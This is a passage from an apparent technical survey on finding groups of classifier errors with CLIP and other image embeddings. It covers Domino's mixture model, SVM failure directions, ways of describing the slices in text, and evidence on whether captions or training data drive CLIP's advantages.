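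Differences between images seem to correspond to differences between texts, even though CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions (the modality gap). Trager and colleagues searched for photographs of a particular shirt in a described setting. They took the text vector for "a person wearing a shirt" in that setting, subtracted the average image vector for shirts, and added that shirt's average image vector. The search score (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct photograph, times 100) was 37.0, compared with 21.7 for averaging the text and image vectors.

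Directions in CLIP's embedding space cover more than objects. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) finds directions that correspond to "man skateboarding", "holding umbrella", "wooden" and "black and white". Error slices often involve such actions, materials and photographic styles.

This structure can also arise without training on text. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) consider linear classifiers that learn attributes from some combinations, such as red squares and blue circles, and must then recognise them in every other combination. They prove that if these classifiers always succeed, and are equally confident whichever combinations they learned from, the embedding must be a sum of one vector per attribute, with the directions for different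 attributes perpendicular. Such an embedding needs at least as many dimensions as there are attributes, so the single line left by a fully collapsed two-class network can hold only one attribute.

Real networks partly fit this description. Uselis and colleagues, using mostly computer-generated images, found that a sum of separate vectors explained 40–60% of the variation relevant to known attributes, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. The average cosine similarity between directions for different attributes was about 0.1 in trained networks and 0.32 in an untrained one. The results were similar for CLIP and DINO, and in both families, networks that fitted the description better were also better at recognising attributes in new combinations.

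Other work also suggests that image-only networks record many of the same attributes as CLIP. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) relies on the observation that a linear map can translate other vision models' embeddings into CLIP's. *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (Li, Phan and colleagues, 2025) splits embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2, a later version of DINO, into parts for broad concepts such as "animal". Searching with one part found more relevant images than searching with the whole vector, even for finer categories that the method had not learned from labels. When a search for dogs uses the whole vector, a photograph of a similar scene may rank highly even if it contains no dog.

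### Language, data or independence

If CLIP finds error slices that the classifier's activations do not reveal, there are at least three possible reasons. Training on captions may have led CLIP to encode attributes that people recognise. Training on a large and varied set of images may have helped, whatever text came with them. Or CLIP may help simply because it is a different network and does not miss the same features as the classifier.

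Comparing the original CLIP and DINO cannot separate the effect of language from the effect of data. CLIP was trained on 400 million images for 32 passes (12.8 billion images in total), while DINO was trained on the 1.28 million images in ImageNet for 300 passes (384 million in total). *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed this difference by training both methods from scratch on the same 10 million web images, with the same image encoder design, number of passes (20) and learning rate. CLIP received the images' captions, while DINO learned to produce matching outputs for differently altered versions of each image.

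The table shows the accuracy of linear classifiers trained on each embedding, in percent.

| | Original CLIP | Original DINO | Matched CLIP | Matched DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.5 | 76.1 | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.4 | 93.5 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| Car models | 80.8 | 61.2 | 74.7 | 54.1 |
| Flower species | 89.7 | 83.2 | 78.7 | 80.7 |
| Bird species | 74.9 | 71.0 | 52.3 | 43.0 |

CLIP's lead of about 20 points on car models is almost the same whether or not the training data are matched, so it probably comes from the captions. Web text often names a car's make and model, which would explain the size of the lead. On flowers, CLIP's lead disappears when the data are matched, which suggests that the lead came from its data. The bird results are harder to interpret. The original DINO did far better on birds than the DINO trained on matched data, although it trained on fewer distinct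 images. This may be because ImageNet includes many birds, in which case the content of the training images matters as well as their number.

Liu and colleagues then looked for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one of the matched networks' embeddings and below 0.5 in the other. Pairs that only CLIP placed close together tended to show the same kind of object, or contain the same written text, in different styles. Pairs that only DINO placed close together tended to share colours or a visual style. This suggests that CLIP would be better at grouping a classifier's errors on, say, vintage cars, while DINO might be better if the errors shared a colour cast.

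A follow-up measurement supports only half of this contrast. For images of different letters and digits, the average cosine similarity was 0.713 in CLIP and 0.877 in DINO, so CLIP separated the symbols more clearly. For images of simple patterns such as grids and dots, the averages were 0.497 and 0.478, a very small difference in DINO's favour. Cosine similarities from two embeddings also aren't directly comparable.

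Liu and colleagues connected the CLIP and DINO encoders separately to a language model and asked questions about images. On questions that required reading text, CLIP scored 47.5% and DINO 40.0%. On general questions, both scored 46.2%, but with a different language model CLIP scored 57.9% and DINO 54.0%. Replacing CLIP's loss with the one used in SigLIP, or its text encoder with a large pretrained language model, did not improve the results.

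This is good evidence that captions have an effect of their own, mainly on fine distinctions, on written text, and on which images count as similar. It also suggests that data accounts for much of CLIP's general ability to recognise objects. The comparison cannot test the third explanation, because neither network was connected to a classifier under study. Liu and colleagues also did not test slice discovery. They trained linear classifiers on labels, which can reveal a direction that has little effect on distances. Their analysis of image pairs is closer to what a slice discovery method does, but it relies on examples selected from the extremes.

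### More images can partly replace captions

The value of captions also depends on the amount of training data. Santurkar and colleagues compared CLIP with SimCLR, which uses almost the same contrastive loss but matches each image with an altered copy of itself instead of a caption. They trained both on COCO with the same kinds of image alterations. Average accuracy on other datasets was 56.0% for SimCLR and 57.5% for CLIP, or 61.3% when CLIP used all five captions for each image. But captions made the embedding worse when there were fewer than about 50,000 COCO images, or fewer than about 500,000 Flickr images with their original titles. Adding text may therefore not help a hospital that trains its own image–text model on a modest archive.

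Santurkar and colleagues also found that SimCLR gained little from extra images, but their suggestion that a caption could be worth more than any number of them now looks too strong. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINOv2 on the same 2 billion web images and tested them on 16 sets of questions about pictures. With 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), CLIP averaged 53.0% and DINOv2 50.8%. From 5 billion parameters upwards, DINOv2 could do better.

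The choice of images mattered too. When Fan and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter DINOv2 only on images containing some text, about half of the collection, its average score rose to 53.4%. Training only on charts, tables and documents, 1.3% of the collection, raised the average to 53.7% and the score on questions about text and charts from 26.8% to 40.4%, above CLIP's 36.1%. Versions trained on ImageNet alone did worse on every measure and did not improve with size. An image-only embedding therefore seems to need varied data to match CLIP, which may explain why networks pretrained on ImageNet make a weak comparison.

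Despite these results, the two embeddings may still arrange images differently. Fan and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions from each embedding, and it could learn to use attributes that barely affect the distances between images. They found that DINOv2's embeddings became more similar to those of language models as DINOv2 was trained on more data, but *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) reports that alignment between images and language still depends strongly on the training method. Captions might therefore remain useful for slice discovery even where a large image-only network answers questions equally well.

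Independence from the classifier is not sufficient by itself. A network with random weights is independent of every classifier, yet the untrained network that Uselis and colleagues tested was consistently among the worst at recognising attributes in new combinations. But independence might help in a network that has also learned from varied images. When Eyuboglu and colleagues searched for the errors of real trained classifiers, CLIP did no better than the image-only BiT, though both did better than the classifiers' own activations. Broad training on images and independence from the classifier could explain that result without any contribution from language.

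## Algorithms that find groups of errors in an embedding

Two methods published in 2022 use CLIP embeddings to find groups of errors. Domino, by Eyuboglu and colleagues, divides the images into groups and returns those where the classifier's predictions differ most from the labels. Jain and colleagues look within each class for a failure direction, a line through the embedding space that leads from images the classifier gets right to images it gets wrong. Both methods need labelled images that the classifier was not trained on.

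### Domino's mixture model

A Gaussian mixture model treats a set of points as a blend of several bell-shaped clouds. A point can belong partly to several clouds, in shares that add up to 1. If Domino fitted such a model to CLIP vectors alone, it would group photographs by what they show, and many groups would have nothing to do with the classifier's errors. It therefore models each image's label and the classifier's prediction as well. Every slice *j* has:

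- a prior probability *P*(*S<sub>j</sub>*), roughly the share of all images that belong to it;
- a Gaussian distribution over embeddings, which describes where the slice lies and how far it spreads;
- a categorical distribution over true labels, which is simply a probability for each class;
- a categorical distribution over the classifier's predictions.

For example, in a slice of missed cars, the label might be "car" with probability 0.95 and the prediction "not a car" with probability 0.9.

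If image *i* has embedding *z<sub>i</sub>*, label *y<sub>i</sub>* and prediction *ŷ<sub>i</sub>*, Domino maximizes the log-likelihood

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *P*(*S<sub>j</sub>*) *P*(*z<sub>i</sub>* | *S<sub>j</sub>*) *P*(*y<sub>i</sub>* | *S<sub>j</sub>*)<sup>*γ*</sup> *P*(*ŷ<sub>i</sub>* | *S<sub>j</sub>*)<sup>*γ*</sup>.

The exponent *γ* controls how much the label and prediction count compared with the embedding. Domino finds the maximum with expectation–maximization, a standard procedure that alternates between two steps. The first step computes each image's share in each slice, which is that slice's term in the inner sum divided by the whole sum. The second re-estimates every slice's distributions from the images, weighting each image by its share in that slice.

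Suppose the classifier misses a car in the snow, and the image could belong to either of two slices with equal priors. One contains snowy scenes that the classifier mostly gets right, and the other contains missed cars, mostly at dusk. The embedding fits the snowy slice better, with a likelihood of 0.30 against 0.10, but the label and prediction fit the missed cars better, with a combined probability of 0.8 against 0.2.

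| *γ* | Weight of the snowy slice | Weight of the missed cars | Share of the missed cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 57% |
| 10 | 0.30 × 0.2<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.00000003 | 0.10 × 0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.011 | almost 100% |

With *γ* = 0, the image mostly joins the images it resembles. With *γ* = 10, the value that Eyuboglu and colleagues used, it joins images that share its type of error, although it looks less like them. If this happens to many images, the second slice will have a very high error rate, but it will contain cars missed for many different reasons, and a person may not see what they have in common. Raising *γ* therefore favours underperformance over coherence.

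The example exaggerates the effect, because a real embedding favours one slice by far more than three to one. Domino usually works with 128 coordinates, and the Gaussian likelihood multiplies a term for each. Suppose two slices have the same spread, and an image lies at the centre of the first and half a standard deviation from the centre of the second in every coordinate. The embedding then favours the first slice by a factor of e<sup>16</sup>, or about 9 million. Suppose also that the label and prediction favour the second slice by four to one, as above. Raising this to the tenth power gives a factor of only about 1 million, so the second slice's share is about 11%. With *γ* = 1 it would be practically zero, which may be why such a large exponent was necessary. Eyuboglu and colleagues had a similar problem when they appended each image's loss to its embedding and used ordinary clustering.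 This often failed to find error slices, probably because the other coordinates outweighed the loss.

The right value of *γ* therefore depends on the embedding, and a developer has no true slices to tune it against. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering *γ* when slices seem incoherent and raising it when the classifier does well on them. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) describes *γ* as hard to tune.

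### From the mixture to a list of slices

The full procedure has four steps:

1. If the embedding has more than 256 dimensions, reduce it to 128 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most. This makes the fitting much faster.
2. Set up 25 slices, and assign each to one cell of the confusion matrix, the table that sorts images by true label and prediction. With two classes there are four cells, so each gets at least six slices. Add a little random noise so that slices in the same cell don't start out identical.
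3. Fit the mixture. Each slice has its own spread in every coordinate, but the model ignores correlations between coordinates within a slice.
4. For each slice, take the difference between the probability of each class among the predictions and among the labels, and add up the absolute values. Return the slices with the largest totals.

If 90% of a slice's images show cars but the classifier predicts "car" for only 20%, the total is 0.7 for "car" plus 0.7 for "not a car", or 1.4. A slice that the classifier classifies perfectly has a total of 0. Domino fits more slices than it returns because the mixture also groups images that the classifier gets right.

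This ranking can miss slices in which opposite errors cancel out. If half of a slice consists of missed cars and the other half of other objects mistaken for cars, the labels and the predictions are both 50% "car", so the total is 0 even though every prediction is wrong. Starting from the confusion matrix reduces this risk because each slice begins with almost only one type of outcome. When Eyuboglu and colleagues started from k-means clusters of the embeddings instead, the slices mixed types, such as false positives and true positives.

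The first step, principal component analysis, can also discard most of the information about an attribute that barely affects the embedding. No value of *γ* will recover that information.

### How well the mixture works

Eyuboglu and colleagues ran several algorithms on the same image–text embeddings and measured precision-at-10, the share of the ten highest-ranked images in a discovered slice that belong to the true slice. On photographs with slices that were rare or had noisy labels, Domino's mixture model averaged 0.639, about twice the score of the next best algorithm, GEORGE.

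On correlation slices, however, it did worse than a baseline that uses no embedding and returns the cells of the confusion matrix. This makes sense for a classifier that relies heavily on the misleading attribute. For example, the necktie detector's false positives would mostly be people with glasses and no tie, so the false-positive cell would nearly match the slice.

A slice can also be badly mixed even when the results on its top ten images are good. Konforti and colleagues measured the share of images that belonged to the true group, both in the top ten (precision-at-10) and in the whole discovered slice. With an ordinary classifier on Waterbirds, Domino scored 0.53 for the top ten and 0.05 for the whole slice. About 5% of each kind of bird appears on the unusual background, so the whole slice was no purer than the class it came from. The scores were closer on CelebA (0.61 and 0.49) and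 on MetaShift, a set of photographs of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors (0.75 and 0.58). They used the silhouette score to choose the number of slices, from 2 to 20, so some of the mixing may come from fitting too few. Still, a developer who recognised "waterbirds on land" from the top images should not take the slice's error rate as the error rate for waterbirds on land.

*Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) reports that Domino missed most of the slices with the highest error in Waterbirds and in FairFace, a collection of face photographs, when the test images resembled the training images. On FairFace, Domino returned slices of the most common ethnic group instead of the minorities on which the classifier did worse.

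One possible reason is that a Gaussian describes many slices poorly. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* that a more specific group is not always more compact. In CelebA, the variance of the embeddings was 36.2 for blond people and 39.6 for blond men. A mixture model can give blond men a wider Gaussian, but that is also likely to include more women.

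Yu and colleagues instead link each image to its nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space. They then search for a set of images, of a chosen size, with a high loss and many links between its members. The set can be long or curved, as long as neighbouring images connect it. The table shows precision-at-10, in percent, on 886 benchmark tasks that Eyuboglu and colleagues released.

| | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Noisy-label slices |
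|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| Neighbour links | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |

Using neighbour links improves on Domino by about 9 to 11 points on every kind of slice, so the choice of algorithm matters a lot. But this method still relies on the embedding to place images with the same attribute near each other.

Other researchers doubt that searching regions of an embedding is the right way to find groups of errors. *FailureAtlas* (2025) argues that many slices have poor coherence because embeddings are entangled, which makes different attributes hard to separate. It describes newer methods that first tag every image with attributes, often using a language model that accepts images, and then group images by their tags. *GH-ESD* (2025) objects that these methods assume every failure can be broken down into independent tags.

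Wang and colleagues change the meaning of coherence itself. They require the errors in a slice to be "wrong for the same reason", and judge this by which training images most influenced each prediction. In the simplest version of their method, which considers only the classifier's last layer, two images count as similar when

((*y* − *p*)·(*y*′ − *p*′)) (*x*·*x*′)

is large. Here *x* and *x*′ are the images' activations, *y* and *y*′ are their labels, written as a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and *p* and *p*′ are the predicted probabilities. The first factor is large when the classifier makes the same mistake on both images, so the method needs no *γ*. It did better than earlier methods on two benchmarks. But two errors can have a common cause in the training data without sharing an attribute that a person would recognise, and the method goes back to relying on the classifier's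 own activations.

### Failure directions

Jain and colleagues first ask whether a linear model can predict, from an image's CLIP vector, if the classifier labeled the image correctly. This should be possible if the errors in a class share an attribute and the embedding represents that attribute as a direction.

For each class, they train a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two groups of points with a flat boundary and tries to leave a wide margin on both sides. Let *x<sub>i</sub>* be the processed CLIP vector of image *i*, and let *c<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the classifier was right and −1 if it was wrong. The SVM chooses a vector *w* and a number *b* to minimize

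½‖*w*‖² + *C* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> max(0, 1 − *c<sub>i</sub>*(*w*·*x<sub>i</sub>* + *b*)).

The first term favours a wide margin, because the margin on each side is 1/‖*w*‖. The second penalises images that are on the wrong side of the boundary or inside the margin, and *C* sets the balance between the two terms. The vector *w*, which is perpendicular to the boundary, is the failure direction. The score *w*·*x* + *b* ranks all images in the class, and those with the most negative scores are the hardest according to the SVM. In the class "old" of the age classifier described earlier, *w* should point roughly from old women to old men.

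Before training the SVM, Jain and colleagues shift and rescale each coordinate of the CLIP vectors to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the training images. They call this whitening, though that term usually also implies removing correlations between coordinates. Rescaling matters because the SVM's objective favors directions in which images differ a lot. If an attribute's effect on the embedding shrinks by a factor of ten, *w* must be ten times as long to give the same scores, which makes the first term of the objective a hundred times larger. As with clustering, rescaling coordinates one at a time only partly solves this. Jain and colleagues then scale each vector to a length of 1, so that an image's score depends only on the direction of its vector. Captions can be scored the same way.

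Most classifiers are right more often than wrong, so the SVM gives correctly classified images and errors equal total weight. Its performance is measured by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correctly classified images and the share of errors that it identifies. An SVM that identifies 80% of the correctly classified images and 70% of the errors scores 75%, while one that labels every image as correctly classified scores 50%, regardless of the classifier's accuracy.

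Jain and colleagues compute this score by two-fold cross-validation. They train the SVM on half of the images, test it on the other half, then swap the halves. They use the result to choose *C* and to measure how consistent the failure is. Testing on separate images is essential because a flat boundary in CLIP's 512-dimensional space can almost always separate up to 513 points perfectly, whatever their labels. With a small validation set, an SVM could therefore fit random errors on the images it was trained on, but it would do no better than guessing on new ones.

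### Tests on faces and on scarce subclasses

The main test used the age classifier trained on four old men for each old woman and four young women for each young man. Jain and colleagues trained the SVMs on 1,795 validation images from each of the four groups, then applied them to CelebA's standard test images. Old women and young men made up 33% of the data (apparently the test images, since they were only 20% of the training images), but 89% of the images that the SVMs flagged as errors.

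A fairer comparison is with the classifier's actual mistakes. The accuracies reported for the four groups imply that old women and young men account for roughly 70% of these mistakes, so even a plain list of errors would point towards gender. The SVMs made the pattern clearer because they can leave out mistakes that don't fit the main trend and flag old women whom the classifier labelled correctly.

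The SVMs also ranked the minority gender in each class higher than either the classifier's confidence or Domino (with *γ* = 10 and two slices) did. This test suits failure directions because a single planted attribute causes most of the errors in each class.

Other results also suggest that the method was responding to the planted correlation. The SVMs' cross-validated accuracy rose as Jain and colleagues increased the ratio of the common groups to the scarce ones from 1 to 8. The method still found gender when the validation set was as unbalanced as the training set, with 810 images from each hard group and 3,240 from each easy one. The researchers also used the SVMs to flag training images, then doubled the weight of those images when they retrained the classifier. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.8% for old women and from 56.8% to 59.0% for young men. These gains are small, but the flagged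 images were nearly as useful as the true group labels, which gave 56.9% and 60.0% with the same doubling.

The second test, on rare slices, used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 20 broad classes, each with five equally common subclasses. "Aquatic mammals", for example, includes beavers and dolphins. Jain and colleagues removed 75% of one subclass from each broad class in the training data, so that the subclass made up about 6% of its class, and trained a classifier to recognise only the broad classes. The test images ranked hardest by the SVMs included a larger share of the scarce subclass than those ranked hardest by the classifier's confidence. The SVMs' cross-validated accuracy was higher when more of the subclass was missing, and in classes where the subclass accounted for more of the errors.

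They then added 100 new images to each broad class. Overall accuracy rose from 69.6% to 72.0% when they chose the images using the SVMs, 71.6% using the classifier's confidence, and 71.2% at random. Using the SVMs also gave the largest improvement on the scarce subclasses. However, for each broad class, Jain and colleagues had removed images from the subclass that was hardest for a classifier trained on the full data. The experiment shows that the method can find subclasses that are both scarce and difficult, but not that it can find those that are only scarce.

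### One direction or several groups

A failure direction gives only one pattern for each class. Suppose the age classifier fails on old women and on old people in dim light, and the embedding represents gender and light by perpendicular directions. The SVM's direction will point partly towards women and partly towards dim light. The images it ranks as hardest will be women in dim light, followed by a mixture of women in good light and men in dim light, and a reviewer might notice only one of the two problems. Domino could put the two problems in separate slices.

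Jain and colleagues added noise to half of their ImageNet validation images. Their SVMs ranked the noisy images as harder overall, but some of the hardest photographs of a tench, a kind of fish, had no added noise. These may have been hard because the fish was in a strange position. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that Domino can distinguish several failures in one class more easily than their SVMs can.

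A linear model can also miss a failure completely. If a classifier fails on very dark and very bright photographs but does well on those in between, the errors lie on both sides of the correct images. No flat boundary can separate the errors from the correct images, and balanced accuracy may stay near 50% even if the embedding represents brightness perfectly. A Gaussian mixture could place one component at each end.

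However, this flexibility requires more data. In 128 dimensions, Domino has to fit 128 means and 128 spreads for each slice, or 6,400 numbers for 25 slices, not counting the probabilities. An SVM has 513 numbers to fit for each class, and it uses every image in the class to fit them. With a few dozen errors that share one main cause, I expect the SVM to be more reliable.

In *FACTS*, Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) try to improve on both designs. They argue that failure directions can diagnose only one slice per class, and that Domino fails when the misleading correlation is very strong. Their method first trains a classifier with a heavy penalty on large weights, which makes it rely even more on the misleading attribute. It then fits a separate mixture model for each class. The classifier's predictions are used to separate out images that break the correlation, and CLIP vectors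 are used to keep each group coherent. One of their tests had six classes with five error slices each, so one direction per class could not have isolated them all. Across their tests, precision-at-10 was up to 35 points higher than with earlier methods.

### What happens when the embedding is poor

Suppose a car detector fails at night, but the embedding does not represent darkness. The missed night-time cars are then scattered among the daytime ones, and no Gaussian can isolate them. Domino will still return slices with high error rates, because it also uses the labels and predictions. In the extreme case where all images have the same embedding, the shares depend only on the labels and predictions, and the slices are just pieces of the confusion matrix. The developer cannot tell this from the error rates, and has to look at the images and notice that they have no common theme.

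Failure directions make this case easier to detect, because the SVM cannot predict the errors and its cross-validated accuracy stays near 50%. They should also work better when the embedding represents darkness only weakly. Domino's Gaussians may group images by stronger differences, such as the type of street. The SVM, like a linear probe, learns from labels, here whether the classifier was right or wrong on each image, so it can still find the weak direction if there are enough errors.

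But an SVM can score highly without finding a direction that reflects anything the errors have in common. When Jain and colleagues used the classifier's own activations instead of CLIP, the SVM's ranking closely followed the classifier's confidence. Errors tend to have low confidence whatever their cause, so this ranking can predict many of them.

Both algorithms can also miss information that a good embedding contains. In *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) generated captions for a classifier's errors and extracted common keywords, such as "man" for blond people the classifier had missed. They then used CLIP to find images that matched the keywords. This identified blond men in CelebA and waterbirds on land almost perfectly, and much more accurately than Domino or failure directions did. CLIP's embeddings therefore contained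 enough information to separate these groups, but neither algorithm recovered all of it from the errors alone.

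## Putting the discovered groups into words

Domino and the failure-direction method both rank images, but someone still has to describe what the top-ranked images have in common. An image–text embedding such as CLIP can help because it represents phrases and images as vectors in the same space, so a program can compare a phrase with a whole slice. An image-only embedding does not allow this comparison directly.

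### Ranking phrases against a slice

Domino picks its descriptions from a list of candidate phrases, which can come from a different source than the images. For ImageNet photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues made the phrases by adding "a photo of" before each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. For CelebA faces, they wrote thirty templates with gaps, had a language model fill the gaps in 100,000 ways, and kept the 10,000 that the model scored as most natural. For chest X-rays, the candidates were physicians' reports.

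The procedure has four steps:

1. Encode every phrase with the text encoder.
2. Average the image vectors in the slice, weighting each image by its share in the slice.
3. Find the most common class in the slice, average the vectors of all images in that class, and subtract this from the slice average.
4. Take the dot product of the result with each phrase's vector, and return the phrases with the highest values.

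If *t* is the vector of a phrase, its score is therefore *t*·(*z̄*<sub>slice</sub> − *z̄*<sub>class</sub>).

Without the subtraction, the top phrases would mostly name the class. Suppose a car detector misses cars in the snow, and three phrases have these dot products:

| Phrase | With the slice average | With the class average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a car" | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.01 |
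| "a photo of snow" | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| "a photo of a dog" | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

The slice average is most similar to "a photo of a car", which the developer already knows. After the class average is subtracted, snow comes first, because snow distinguishes these cars from other cars. The size of the slice does not affect the order. If the slice makes up a share *p* of its class, the difference is (1 − *p*) times the difference between the slice average and the average of the rest of the class, so every score changes by the same factor.

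Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, measured how much a similar subtraction changes the embedding. They took dog photographs covering 93 breeds and subtracted the class average from each image's vector. The images had grouped strongly by breed, but the subtraction lowered the silhouette score from 0.64 to −0.13. They no longer grouped by breed, so other differences could show.

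The subtraction had almost no effect on 289 video frames of military vehicles. Alblas and colleagues suggest that this was because the embedding represented vehicle types poorly and the vehicles appeared in surroundings that varied little. If most tanks in a dataset stand in snow, the average tank vector also contains snow, so subtracting it removes part of the background along with the tank.

A slice defined by something missing is also hard to describe this way. For collapsed lungs without a drain, the difference should point away from drains. Reports that mention a drain would then rank near the bottom of the list, and those that match whatever else distinguishes these patients would rank near the top, so a developer would have to read both ends.

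Eyuboglu and colleagues tested the descriptions on photographs with known slices. The table shows how often Domino ranked the slice's name or a synonym highly.

| | Rare slices | Correlation slices | Noisy-label slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 34.7% | 41.0% | 39.0% |
| In the top ten | 57.4% | 55.4% | 48.7% |

Guessing at random from a list of 10,000 phrases would almost never put the right name first, so the slice averages clearly contain useful information. But the first phrase was wrong in about six cases out of ten, and a developer who doesn't know the answer can't tell which cases those are. The test may also overstate the method's accuracy, because most of the slices were ImageNet categories or CelebA attributes, which tend to have short, common names. However, it gave no credit for related phrases that might still have helped a developer. For X-rays, Eyuboglu and colleagues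 give only examples, which mix accurate and inaccurate report fragments.

### Captions along a failure direction

Jain and colleagues score captions with the SVM itself, without averaging a slice. They start with a reference caption *r* that fits every image, such as "a photo of a person", and a more specific caption *c*. They then score

(*c* − *r*) / ‖*c* − *r*‖,

which represents only what the specific caption adds. The captions with the most negative scores should describe the images that the classifier gets wrong, and those with the most positive scores the images it gets right. This helps with missing attributes: if a classifier relies on drains, "with a drain" should appear among the captions for easy images.

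For the age classifier that did badly on old women and young men, the three hardest captions for the class "old" all described young women, with an oval face, heavy makeup or brown hair. The three hardest for "young" described men. Domino's top phrases for one of its two slices were "a photo of her debut album", "a photo of carole lombard" (a 1930s film star) and "a photo of tina turner". Its top phrases for the other slice described a "compelling", a "satisfied" and a "hungry" man.

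Both methods pointed to gender, but it would be harder for a developer to see in Domino's phrases. Jain and colleagues explain the odd results by noting that Domino chooses the phrase closest to the average of a slice, and that phrase can be very specific. The candidate lists probably mattered too. Jain and colleagues built about 300 captions by combining "old" or "young", "man" or "woman", and details from CelebA's own attribute labels, so their list included gender but not Carole Lombard.

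Another check of the captions used CIFAR-100 classifiers that had seen few examples of one subclass in each broad class. The hardest caption named the scarce subclass in 80% of the 20 broad classes, and one of the two hardest did so in 95%. With five candidates for each class, guessing would have given 20% and 40%. This is good evidence that the direction is meaningful in text, but choosing among five captions is much easier than choosing from 10,000 phrases.

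Searching a short list of candidate captions produces tidy descriptions, but someone has to think of the right attribute beforehand. Jain and colleagues avoid this by rotating the reference caption's CLIP vector slightly towards the failing side, then generating pictures from the result with an image generator that accepts CLIP vectors as input. This removes the need to write candidate captions, though a person still has to interpret the pictures.

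### Crossing the modality gap

A direction learned from images can rank texts even though CLIP puts images and texts in separate regions of its embedding space. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* examines this separation, called the modality gap, and explains when a model trained on image vectors also works on text vectors.

The gap between image and text vectors is large. For COCO photographs, the average distance between an image vector *x* and its caption's vector *y* was 1.18. Both vectors have length 1, so ‖*x* − *y*‖² = 2 − 2*x*·*y*, and a distance of 1.18 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.30.

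However, the gap is also consistent. For any one class, the average difference between image and caption embeddings pointed in nearly the same direction as the overall average difference *g*, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 (0.70 for individual pairs). So, roughly, *x* = *y* + *g*, where *x* is an image's embedding and *y* is its caption's. Images also differ very little from each other along *g*.

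These two facts are enough for a linear model to transfer. The model gives an image the score *w*·*x* + *b*. Training includes a penalty on large weights, and a weight along *g* would not help to tell images apart, so training leaves *w* perpendicular to *g*. The score of the image is then

*w*·(*y* + *g*) + *b* = *w*·*y* + *b*,

which is also the score of its caption. The paper proves this for linear models with a penalised squared error, on the assumption that the gap is exactly constant and perpendicular to the variation between images. Jain and colleagues' SVM has a different error term but the same kind of penalty, so the argument should carry over approximately.

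Working with differences also helps both captioning methods. Domino subtracts one average image embedding from another, so *g* cancels. Jain and colleagues subtract one text vector from another, which removes whatever all texts have in common.

In practice, a classifier trained on image vectors loses some accuracy when it is given text vectors. In the paper, a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors to recognise 80 kinds of object in COCO had an F1 score of 67.9% on images but 54.3% on captions. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and here it is averaged over the objects. Subtracting the average image vector from every image vector, and the average caption vector from every caption vector, raised the caption score to 61.7% and left the image score almost unchanged. Some of the remaining difference may arise because captions don't mention every object in the picture.

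The paper's method, DrML, uses this transfer to look for error slices without test images. It combines attributes into sentences such as "a photo of a [species] on the ocean", feeds their vectors to the classifier as if they came from images, and looks for groups of sentences it misclassifies. The table compares these predictions with the classifiers' accuracy on real images. The second classifier had to recognise shapes, and its training images showed only orange triangles and green squares.

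| Group | Accuracy predicted from text | Accuracy on images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 32.6% | 32.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 70.3% | 65.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Landbirds on land | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Green triangles | 16.4% | 6.2% |
| Orange squares | 29.9% | 3.4% |
| Pink triangles | 50.4% | 98.6% |
| Red triangles | 56.5% | 99.5% |

The predictions for birds are very close. For shapes, the text-based predictions correctly identified the two worst groups. But they also included serious failures on pink and red triangles, which the classifier recognised almost perfectly, so a developer relying on text alone would have tried to fix two nonexistent problems.

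The wording of the sentences also matters. For a gender classifier on FairFace, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy across groups rose from 0.18 with simple prompts to 0.70 with more fluent ones. DrML also requires a classifier that takes CLIP's vectors as input, which rules out most of the classifiers discussed so far. Domino and failure directions need only the classifier's predictions.

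### Generated descriptions and named attributes

Choosing from a list limits what a description can contain. Alblas and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO instead have a generative model write descriptions of the images. They subtract the class average from each image's vector, reduce the result to 10 dimensions with UMAP, and cluster the images without using the classifier's predictions. They then put ten images from each cluster into a collage and ask GPT-5 mini to describe what the images share in up to five words. They tell the model to ignore the class and look for things that might cause mistakes, such as lighting or background.

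On 887 photographs of dogs, the method found nine clusters but left 469 images unclustered. Alblas and colleagues checked eight clusters by hand and found that the leading words for each fitted between 79% and 100% of its images.

It is less clear that the clusters revealed error slices. The breed classifier was right on 90% of all photographs but 71% of those in the worst cluster, which GPT-5 mini described with phrases such as "cluttered backgrounds" and "low resolution/blur". But this cluster had only 14 images, so the classifier made four mistakes where one or two would be normal. A random group of 14 would contain at least four mistakes about 4% of the time, and this could have happened in any of the nine clusters.

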